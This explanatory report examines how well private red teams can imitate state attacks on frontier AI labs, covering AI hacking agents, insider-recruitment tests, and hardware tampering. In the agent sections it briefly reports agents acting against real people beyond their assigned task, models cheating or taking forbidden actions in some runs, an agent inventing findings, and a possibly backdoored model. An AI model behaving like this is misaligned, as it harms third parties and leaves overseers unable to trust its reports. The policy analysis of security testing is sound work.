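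Finding a weakness does little good if nobody fixes it. An article by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration ran covert tests at airports but didn't require local officials to act on the recommendations, or check whether they had. CFR argues that a test whose findings are ignored can be far worse than no test. *AI Security Priorities* suggests, as an example, allowing two weeks to fix urgent weaknesses and four weeks for high-priority ones, then retesting.

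Those deadlines look realistic for ordinary software. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that the company closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of a security campaign involving more than 250 people. The campaign also showed why retesting is necessary, because follow-up checks found that some repairs engineers had added to the code were not running on the company's machines.

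Weaknesses in buildings and chips will take longer to fix. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that new security features in AI chips need years of development, so a four-week deadline would be meaningless. *AI Security Priorities* asks for criteria to identify problems that need a new design instead of a patch, and for rules on weaknesses that testers noticed but couldn't exploit in the time available. Such rules are sensible because a state might have enough time to exploit those weaknesses.

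None of this would bind a lab unless its own policies or regulation required it. The agenda also suggests approving elite testing firms in advance and paying them in ways that reward thorough work. Both ideas could improve the tests, but a list of approved firms could also favour companies that help write the criteria, possibly including Irregular.

### "No real attacker could do that"

If testers given so much help reach the weights, the lab can make the excuse that they succeeded only because they had a login and a set of plans that no spy would have.

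The TSA has used a similar defence. According to HSToday, its head, John Pistole, told Congress in 2013 that the agency's undercover testers knew its procedures exactly and could hide items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could. Two years later ABC News reported that testers had got past airport screeners in 95 per cent of attempts. In a radio interview, KVNF's *ABC News Report Is 'Very Disconcerting,' Former TSA Administrator Says* (2015), Pistole, by then out of office, called the result very disconcerting but repeated that the testers had known the procedures and the machines' capabilities.

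In *Reassessing Airport Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the TSA had been failing such tests since its creation and that the latest testers had shown no special skill at hiding things. In one case, according to the interviewer, screeners patted down a tester and missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

Pistole was right that a covert test leaves out the intelligence work that might stop a real plot before anyone reaches the airport. Likewise, a lab's own government might warn it of an attack by a foreign service, but the lab would get no such warning of a test. So if the testers succeed in an assumed-breach test, the lab learns that particular defences failed, but not that a theft is likely.

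The best reply to the wider objection is to agree on what counts as realistic before the test starts. Under the ECB's rules, the information testers receive in advance must be something an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained. The bank's own control team and the authority's test manager both approve every leg-up, and the testers list each one in their report. A lab that had agreed in writing that a state could obtain an engineer's login would find it hard to call the login unrealistic afterwards.

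Testers can also take the advantages away one at a time. Banerjee and Aarne propose this for exercises in which a red team tries to tamper with a model. The team starts with maximum access and knowledge, then loses some in each round until the defenders can detect and block it. In a test of weight theft, the team might win with a login and full plans, win again with the login alone, and fail without it. That would narrow the argument to how easily a state could get a login. Several rounds would cost more, though, and the defenders might do better in the later ones only because they had practised.

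Sometimes testers don't need the help. In 1997 an NSA red team took part in Eligible Receiver, a classified American exercise that simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the team used only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and the defences still proved inadequate. A lab's testers should therefore record which of their advantages they used to reach the weights. If they succeeded without using the plans they were given, the lab can't attribute their success to the plans.

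## Do AI hacking agents give private testers a state's abilities?

A lab can lend its testers a login or a set of plans, but not a hundred skilled hackers or a stock of zero-days. AI models can now do some of the skilled work and find some of the zero-days. An AI hacking agent is a language model connected to security tools, which pursues a goal for hours without a person choosing each step. The best agents improved so quickly in 2026 that a private team using them can probably match the hacking in most OC4 operations. They help much less with matching an OC5 operation, because a large part of it isn't hacking.

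### The results of December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking agents on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles a frontier lab more than most practice targets do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over their target without human help in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a weak route for them to find.

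*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test's design. SpecterOps, the firm that stages attacks on OpenAI's own systems, helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The models had to win administrative control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. $168 would pay a human tester for about an hour at the €1,500 a day assumed earlier.

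The network was easier to attack than a real lab in several ways. It had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, along with a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models effectively started from an assumed breach, though without a login. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud systems that frontier labs depend on heavily.

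GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but every run was on the same network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent on that network would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). We also can't estimate from one network how many others the model could take over. However, Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and a private team could add human experts and a bigger budget.

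### How fast the agents improved

An older AISI range simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The network had no active defenders, and the attackers started with access to it.

ExploitBench measures a narrower skill, turning known flaws into working attacks. It gives a model flaws in V8, the browser component described earlier, and scores how far the model gets with each one. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports scores for models from the spring, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's own result for GPT-6 Astra.

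| Model | Weights | 32-step attack completed | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 3 of 10 attempts; a later version, 6 of 10 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 attempts | 40.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 attempts | 32% |

The scores give credit for partial progress. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models in the same comparison averaged about 20. Kimi K3 dates from July, so newer open models may do better.

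Astra's perfect score may overstate its skill, because the model could have seen material about these flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

### A cheaper supply of zero-days

Irregular, the testing company that works for frontier labs, has more directly measured models' ability to find new flaws. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it worked with OpenAI and gave the model 226 challenges on current software and hardware that had no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser. But it solved none in the hardest category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

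OpenAI reports that Astra went further in assessments led by experts, breaking out of a hardened browser and running commands on the underlying computer. The results may differ because the two companies mean different things by "hardened", or because the experts' guidance helped. If the guidance helped, OpenAI's result may better indicate what a good private team could achieve, since such a team would also have experts.

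This weakens the state's advantage in zero-days. A testing firm with a good agent can look for a new flaw during each engagement instead of buying one for millions of dollars. It can then report the flaw to the software's maker and look for another at the next client. But the flaws it finds may not be as valuable as the ones it would have bought. The phone flaw that Irregular describes let an app alter text messages, which is far from a complete break-in.

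A state's stock of zero-days may also be losing value. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared them with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The American firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of the other firms. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw they disclosed when it became public fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms. The size of the effect is uncertain because Anthropic chose the firms and China has different disclosure rules.

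Mosk also found that independent researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code after the launch. A foreign intelligence service could also shift towards specialised software and equipment that fewer people have examined. A lab's testers should probably do the same.

Private testers may have one advantage over a foreign state, because the lab can let their agents read its source code and system settings, which the state would first have to steal. AISI tried this on its own research platform, using several frontier models for two weeks to search a staging copy for misconfigurations. The models helped it find several real problems, which it fixed.

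### What the agents do not supply

Better agents do not remove the legal limits on bribery, interception and break-ins. Those limits matter even more for a lab's research secrets than for its weights because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a research insight.

Agents can make the legal problem worse, because they sometimes go beyond what the client has authorised. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A private firm whose agent entered a cloud company's systems without permission might have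 committed a crime.

Testers also need to check how an agent reached its goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. If an agent claims to have reached a lab's weights, a person has to confirm that it did, and that it did so within the rules.

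AI agents have not yet shown that they can sustain an attack for as long as a state can. Their successes so far took hours or days and were mostly on networks that nobody was monitoring. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, so the large gains in other areas did not extend to stealth. Even if agents could sustain longer attacks, a private tester's engagement would still have a deadline.

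### States have agents too

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's findings because it invented some of them. The models available to states have improved greatly since then.

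The NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The tools also spread quickly. By November, the NCSC was seeing attackers use agent software originally designed for red teams (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so this is evidence of greater speed and scale rather than new abilities.

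With the same hacking agents, private testers come closest to matching a state when the lab is poorly defended. Suppose a private team can afford 50 runs of an agent and a state can afford 5,000, and each run has an independent chance of finding a way to the weights. If that chance is one in ten, the private team has a 99.5 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), and the state's extra runs add almost nothing. If the chance is one in 10,000, the private team has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the state about 39 per cent. As a lab's defences improve, the state's greater resources therefore matter more, and a private team's failure to find a way in becomes less reassuring.

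Real runs are not independent because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so a thousand copies of Astra are not equivalent to a thousand specialists from different professions. A state could also combine several models with its own experts and secret tools.

### Testing a lab with its own model

The best tool for attacking a lab may be a model that the lab itself made. Mosk records that Anthropic was among the firms that received Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. That is sensible for a company fixing its own software, but relying on the same model is a problem for an outside assessor who has to reach an independent judgement.

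The lab decides how much help the assessor gets. In September OpenAI said it would initially limit Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, then extend them through a programme for defenders. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users, and still monitors what they do. If one of those users were testing OpenAI, the company might be able to watch them plan the attack, because the model runs on its servers. It would get no such warning from a foreign intelligence service using a different model.

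The model might also have the same blind spots as the lab. If the lab's engineers had used it to review their code, it could miss the same flaws when the testers ran it. If a state had subverted the model during training, as Banerjee and Aarne describe, the model might overlook exactly the weaknesses that the state planned to use.

A testing firm could reduce its dependence on the lab by also using a rival's model, but then a competitor's servers might hold a list of the lab's weaknesses. An open model avoids this because the testers can run it on their own machines, though one such model, Kimi K3, was clearly weaker than the best closed models in July. The lab could instead give the testers a copy of its own model with the safeguards off, on hardware that the lab's security team can't monitor. Anyone relying on the result would want to know which arrangement the testers used.

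Governments can also cut off access to these tools. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* recounts that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. A British firm that relied on them could have suddenly lost access in the middle of a test.

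### Which attackers a private team can now imitate

In July 2026, before either Astra model came out, *AI Security Priorities* judged that labs could buy red-teaming at OC3 and some of OC4. A team of perhaps ten experts with the best agents, full access to the lab's code and a budget of several million dollars can now plausibly imitate an OC3 attacker and the hacking in most OC4 operations. The evidence is the Zero Energy result and the zero-days Astra found in real products. This is still a judgement, because neither test involved a live security team defending a network like a frontier lab's.

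It also refers to OC4 as RAND described it in 2024, but a state service running a standard operation today can add AI agents to the legal powers it already had.

The evidence doesn't show that private testers using AI agents can imitate an OC5 attacker. RAND defines that level partly by expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. A later model might solve them, which would bring private testers closer to OC5 in technical skill. They would still need someone else to test whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit the lab's staff or tamper with its equipment.

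## May anyone test whether lab staff can be recruited or coerced?

An intelligence service may not need to hack anything if it recruits one well-placed engineer. Insider recruitment means persuading, paying or coercing an employee to help an outside attacker. Testers have less freedom to imitate it than almost any other part of a state operation. They can send staff deceptive messages and, with the lab's agreement, apply for jobs under invented identities. But they can't lawfully threaten an employee, and the main European rules for testing bank security also prohibit bribes.

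### How states recruit

Public guidance from Western counterintelligence agencies describes recruitment as a slow process. A recruiter looks for people with useful access, finds out what they want or fear, builds a relationship through small favours, and only then asks for secrets. The first contact is often a flattering message about consulting work. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

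Intelligence recruiters look for people with money troubles or grievances. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs. Most came from American military and government staff with security clearances. His handlers wanted to know which of his contacts were short of money or unhappy at work.

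Ideology can lead people to spy without any payment. Ana Montes, a Pentagon analyst, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she opposed American policy, and took almost no money. States also put pressure on people through their relatives. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey to press his son to return to China.

At least one state has recruited an employee of a large American technology company. Saudi officials gave Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, a luxury watch and about $300,000 while he looked up private information about the kingdom's critics. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent.

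### Cases at AI companies

The best-documented case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence, which showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He then founded his own company while still at Google. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government.

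In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The trade secret convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

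The case shows that the temptations can look like ordinary career opportunities, in his case a senior job, investors and a public grant. It also shows that someone a judge considered disorganised could copy files for almost a year. It doesn't show that a state recruited him.

A more recent case at OpenAI has not yet gone to trial. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found it about two days later. Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference room* (2026) adds that the company had evidence of plans for more devices, but no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. He is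 charged with intercepting conversations or trying to do so. The government had not said whether he acted alone or for a foreign state, according to the *Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

The labs expect more of this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing describes people seeking jobs there under false identities and warns that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff.

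### What a realistic test would involve

To test whether a state could recruit an engineer with access to a lab's model weights, a tester might pose as an investor, pay the engineer well for a harmless talk, and after several months offer $500,000 for a login. To simulate coercion, the tester might tell an engineer whose parents live abroad that the police there will arrest them unless the engineer helps.

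Testing staff with fake offers would be cruel and would produce weak evidence. If 200 employees can access the weights and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of accepting an offer, a state that approached all 200 would have about a 63 per cent chance of recruiting at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If testers approached only 20 of them, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that all 20 would refuse (0.995²⁰), and the lab might wrongly conclude that none of its staff could be recruited.

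A real intelligence service would approach only people whose debts or grievances it had discovered, because they would be more likely to accept and anyone it approached might report it. Testers could copy that selection only by investigating the private lives of the lab's staff.

### Threats, bribes and employment law

A lab can authorise an attack on its own computers, but it can't consent to a threat on an employee's behalf. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, makes it a crime to threaten to kill or seriously injure someone if the speaker means the threat to be taken seriously and it puts the victim in sustained fear. The law applies even if the speaker never intended to carry out the threat, so a tester could be guilty even if the threat was fake. Other American and European laws against extortion, blackmail and harassment would rule out most other threats that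 a foreign intelligence service might use.

The law on bribes is less clear. California's commercial bribery law covers payments made without the employer's knowledge or consent, so a fake bribe the lab had approved might be legal there. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 has no exception for private testers. They would have to argue that they never intended real misconduct, and few firms would want to try that argument in court.

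Even an approach without a bribe or a threat could breach employment, privacy or discrimination law.

| Issue | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly recording or investigating staff | California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording | The data protection regulator accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances | Employees' consent rarely counts under data protection law, because they can't freely refuse their employer |
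| Damage to the working relationship | Staff may sue over severe emotional distress; federal law protects their right to discuss working conditions | Staff may resign and claim constructive dismissal if the employer has destroyed their trust | In some countries, including Germany, works councils have a say over how employers monitor staff |
| Choosing targets by foreign ties | Federal law bars discrimination by national origin and, in hiring and firing, often by citizenship | The Equality Act 2010 covers nationality and national origin | EU law covers ethnic origin, and some national laws go further |

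European human rights law also makes it hard to justify testing people whom nobody suspects. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Spanish supermarket's hidden cameras above its tills because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft, but it said that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not justify such surveillance. A recruitment test would mostly target staff whom the lab did not suspect.

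A foreign service is likely to target employees with relatives in its own country. If testers did the same, they would single out staff of Chinese, Russian or Saudi origin, which creates a difficulty under discrimination law and could drive away people the labs need. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes foreign nationals as the backbone of the American technology industry, and reports that a member of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset". Testers could choose staff at random instead, which would be fairer but less like a real operation.

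### What the European bank tests allow

The current version of the ECB's framework, dated January 2025, still tells banks to prohibit testers, by contract, from using threats, bribes or blackmail.

But the framework allows a good deal of deception, subject to legal analysis. Testers may deceive staff by email, by telephone and in person, collect employees' account and password data, and send people into the bank "under various guises" to gather intelligence. The firm that researches likely attackers may use covert human sources.

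The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the binding EU regulation on these tests, is less explicit. It prohibits five activities, such as disclosing results without authorisation, but doesn't mention bribes or threats. Its introductory text says testers are expected to exploit staff through "social engineering", which means manipulating people into giving access or information, while respecting ethical and legal boundaries.

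The omission does not amount to permission, because criminal law still applies and the largest banks also come under the ECB's framework. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that the ECB adopted the framework for the tests that significant banks must undergo at least every three years.

Under similar rules, a lab could test its defences against planted applicants. A tester could apply for an engineering job with an invented CV to see whether the lab's interviews and background checks expose the deception. But the tester couldn't lawfully use a forged passport, whereas a state can issue a genuine one in a false name.

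### The comparison with police integrity tests

Some police forces deceive their own officers more aggressively than banks deceive their staff. In an integrity test, investigators stage a situation in which an officer could easily commit misconduct, such as being handed a "lost" wallet full of cash, and watch in secret. New York's police department expanded these tests in the 1990s, after an official inquiry found that officers had been robbing drug dealers.

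In well-run schemes, senior officers approve each test, investigators record the whole encounter, and many tests target officers who are already under suspicion. The situation should resemble one that officers meet in their normal work, and the investigators shouldn't urge anyone to take the money. Officers also know that their force runs such tests, which may deter misconduct even if they never face one.

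The main objection is entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal pornography by post. Government agents had written to him for 26 months in the name of invented organisations, and prosecutors couldn't prove that he had been willing to commit the crime before the agents first contacted him. In *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that a prosecutor had been unfairly tried for accepting a bribe, because an undercover officer had repeatedly offered it to him and he had at first refused.

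A test that realistically imitated a spy recruiter would resemble these two cases much more than the lost wallet, because recruiters spend months creating a temptation that didn't exist before and often continue after a refusal.

Entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge, so it has little legal bearing on a lab that doesn't want to prosecute anyone. The lab wants to know whether a state could turn its staff, and a state has no scruples about entrapment. But in practice, failing the test would still damage an engineer's career. Even if the lab promised not to punish anyone who failed, it could hardly let an engineer who had just agreed to sell a login keep access to the weights.

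The test might also make recruitment easier. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* shows that employees who feel more supported by their organisation tend to misbehave less. This correlation doesn't prove that support prevents misconduct, but a lab that secretly tempted or frightened its staff would probably create some of the grievances that recruiters look for.

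A lab could reduce the harm by asking staff to agree in advance to a fake approach at some point in the next two years, with the right to withdraw. Many people might agree to be tested with a fake bribe. But the volunteers would probably be more loyal than average, and all of them would know that an unexpected offer might be a test. Fake threats would work even less well, because people are less afraid of a threat they know may be fake. Journalists may learn how to behave from a mock kidnapping before they go to a war zone, but the exercise doesn't show what they would do in a real one.

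### An employee who plays the insider

The simplest substitute is an assumed-breach test in which an employee agrees to act as a malicious insider, so nobody has to deceive or frighten them. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide to its programme of bank tests, says that simulating malicious insiders with high privileges has proved valuable, because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge.

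If two employees play recruits, such a test can also show whether the lab's rules would stop them from approving each other's requests. It can't measure how many employees would help a foreign service, or how much pressure that would take. Employees who are only playing recruits also won't show the signs of strain or sudden wealth that might expose a real one.

If nobody can measure how recruitable a lab's staff are, the lab should assume that a state can recruit at least one of them and design its defences accordingly. It could, for instance, require two people to approve any large transfer of data. In the earlier example, a state that approached all 200 employees had a 63 per cent chance of recruiting at least one, but only about a 26 per cent chance of recruiting two or more. The two-person rule might help less than these figures suggest, because the first recruit could help the state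 choose and persuade the second.

### Exercises on whether colleagues report

A lab can also test whether its staff would notice and report a recruitment attempt. It might send 100 engineers a message from a fictitious consultancy inviting them to speak at a conference, and count how many tell the security team. Or a volunteer might ask colleagues for files unrelated to their work.

SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2025), written for American financial firms, says that technical tools can't prevent many insider attacks and that the only warning is often a change in someone's behaviour. In Ding's case, the original indictment alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China. An exercise could test whether employees would refuse such a request and report it.

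Banks' tests already produce some evidence about their staff. The Bank of England (2025) sorted the findings from 13 assessments into five areas, one of which was staff culture, awareness and training.

However, an employee loses nothing by reporting a strange message, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would report an approach after accepting several payments or after a threat to a parent. It could also encourage staff to treat foreign colleagues as suspects, so the lab should train them to report specific behaviour and ignore nationality.

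### Vetting, clearances and lie detectors

Vetting examines a person's finances, history and contacts for weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service might exploit. *AI Security Priorities* lists better vetting of people with access to sensitive AI capabilities as an area where labs and governments should work together. Labs can do some vetting themselves, but in the United States only the government can grant a security clearance. It normally clears only citizens whose work requires access to classified information, which would exclude many lab employees.

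Vetting can only catch what is visible at the time. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Alfozan had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, held a green card and lived in America for more than a decade before joining OpenAI. If the allegations are true, an employer would have seen no obvious warning sign in that history. Ding began taking files three years after Google hired him, so even a perfect check on his first day might have found nothing. Governments now continuously monitor many people with clearances, which helps, but a change in someone's loyalties may not appear in any database.

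Routine lie detector screening of a lab's engineers would be illegal in the US. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from requiring or even requesting such tests. An employer may ask an employee to take one when investigating a specific loss, including suspected industrial espionage, but only if it reasonably suspects that employee.

Labs probably lose little from the polygraph ban. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, ten of whom were spies. A fairly accurate polygraph test, set to catch eight of the ten, would also flag 1,598 innocent employees. The test can miss spies too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

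### Does a government assessor have more power?

Governments have some legal powers that private testers lack. The American polygraph law doesn't apply to government employers, and it lets federal agencies test employees of certain defence and intelligence contractors. The government might therefore be able to polygraph some staff at a lab with such contracts. In Britain, the Bribery Act gives the intelligence services a defence if a bribe was necessary for the proper exercise of their functions. A 2021 law also lets British agencies authorise undercover agents to commit crimes when necessary and proportionate, for purposes such as national security.

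The FBI can stage a fake recruitment and pay real money. In 2009 an undercover FBI employee posing as an Israeli intelligence officer approached Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had held high-level clearances. Nozette accepted cash for classified information and later received a 13-year prison sentence. But the FBI already had reasons to suspect him and was investigating a possible crime, not measuring how easily scientists could be corrupted.

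These powers don't clearly allow an agency to bribe or threaten innocent company employees just to test security. A British agency would struggle to show that frightening an engineer was proportionate when a cooperating employee could test most of the same defences. An American agency would also face constitutional limits that don't bind a private firm.

An agency can help more by sharing what it already knows from watching foreign intelligence services. If it discovers that one of them has approached a lab's engineer, it can warn the lab. Neither a private tester nor a staged approach could provide this evidence of a real attempt.

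## Can anyone test for tampered hardware and intercepted deliveries?

A state that can't recruit anyone at a lab might still alter the equipment the lab buys. A hardware implant is a secretly added component or circuit change that gives an attacker access. Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to a buyer to alter it. Either can undermine a lab's software defences, because those defences run on the altered machine. Testers could assess fairly well whether a lab would notice an opened crate or an extra part on a circuit board. But no published method would let a lab confirm that the AI chips it installs are unaltered.

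### The route from design to data centre

Many companies handle an AI server before a lab uses it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, often with circuit blocks licensed from other firms, and sends the layout files to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Other factories package the finished chip and mount it on a board. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro adds the remaining parts and loads the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. Carriers then take the server across one or more borders to a data centre, where technicians install it and later repair it.

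| Stage | Who controls it | What a state could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The designer and its licensors | Circuit blocks and design files |
| Fabrication | The foundry | The layout, or the masks that print it on silicon |
| Packaging and board assembly | Contract manufacturers | Chips and other components on the board |
| Server assembly | The server maker | Firmware, settings and added parts |
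| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses and customs | Whatever an agent can reach by opening the crate |
| Installation and repair | The data centre's owner and contractors | Replacement parts and firmware updates |

In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) consider circuit changes most plausible during design or manufacturing, and firmware changes most plausible during programming or repair. They also point out that no single company can see the whole supply chain.

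An attacker who tampers with hardware has to choose between making a change hard to find and limiting it to the intended victim. A change made at the foundry is very hard to find, but it may end up in chips for thousands of customers, any of whom might discover it. Intercepting a server on its way to a particular data centre lets the attacker target that site much more precisely, but opening the crate may leave traces.

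### Documented cases

The best public evidence of intercepted deliveries comes from the NSA. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency and its partners intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged it and sent it on. Several months later, one implant connected back to the agency and gave it a way into the network. The NSA manager who wrote the article counted these operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit.

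The article became public in May 2014, with photographs of staff opening a Cisco box. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) reports that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. The company also began sending some equipment to fake addresses so that spies would have trouble recognising a particular customer's order.

The Soviet Union had done something similar to the United States decades earlier. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history, describes implants in 16 electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The implants recorded what staff typed and sent it by radio to a listening post. Soviet agents most likely installed them while the typewriters were in customs, and a skilled technician would have needed about half an hour for each machine.

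Soviet implants in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow escaped notice for about eight years. In 1978 an American technician X-rayed some typewriters but checked only the parts connected to the power supply. The implants he was looking for ran on batteries, so he missed them. The NSA searched thoroughly only after an ally found a different Soviet implant in its own embassy. The agency replaced the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment, shipped the old machines home, X-rayed them and compared the images with those of normal machines. The technician who found the first implant noticed an extra coil on a power switch, and he attributed the find to luck.

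In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers diverting them to China. According to Fortune (2025), US law enforcement has tracked shipments this way for decades but has only recently done it with chips. The Reuters story, republished by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, with trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers.

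These trackers reported where a server was, and nobody has said that they did anything else. Reuters' sources didn't know who had inserted them or where, and Dell said it was unaware of any such government initiative. The case shows that someone could hide a device in an AI server before it reached the buyer. It was also an accidental test of buyers' checks, because some resellers found and removed trackers. But some of those trackers were as large as a smartphone, and nobody has published how many the resellers missed.

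A state can also pose as the supplier. Israel arranged to sell the armed group Hezbollah pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries, and thousands of them exploded in Lebanon in September 2024. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners when they arrived and noticed nothing suspicious. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025) suggests using AI to look for anomalies in X-ray images that human inspectors might miss.

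### The disputed Supermicro report

The best-known report of implants in servers is also the most doubtful. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing anonymous sources in companies and the US government, reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards. It named Apple and Amazon among the companies affected. Both denied the report, as did Supermicro (2018), which said it had never found such a chip and no customer had reported one.

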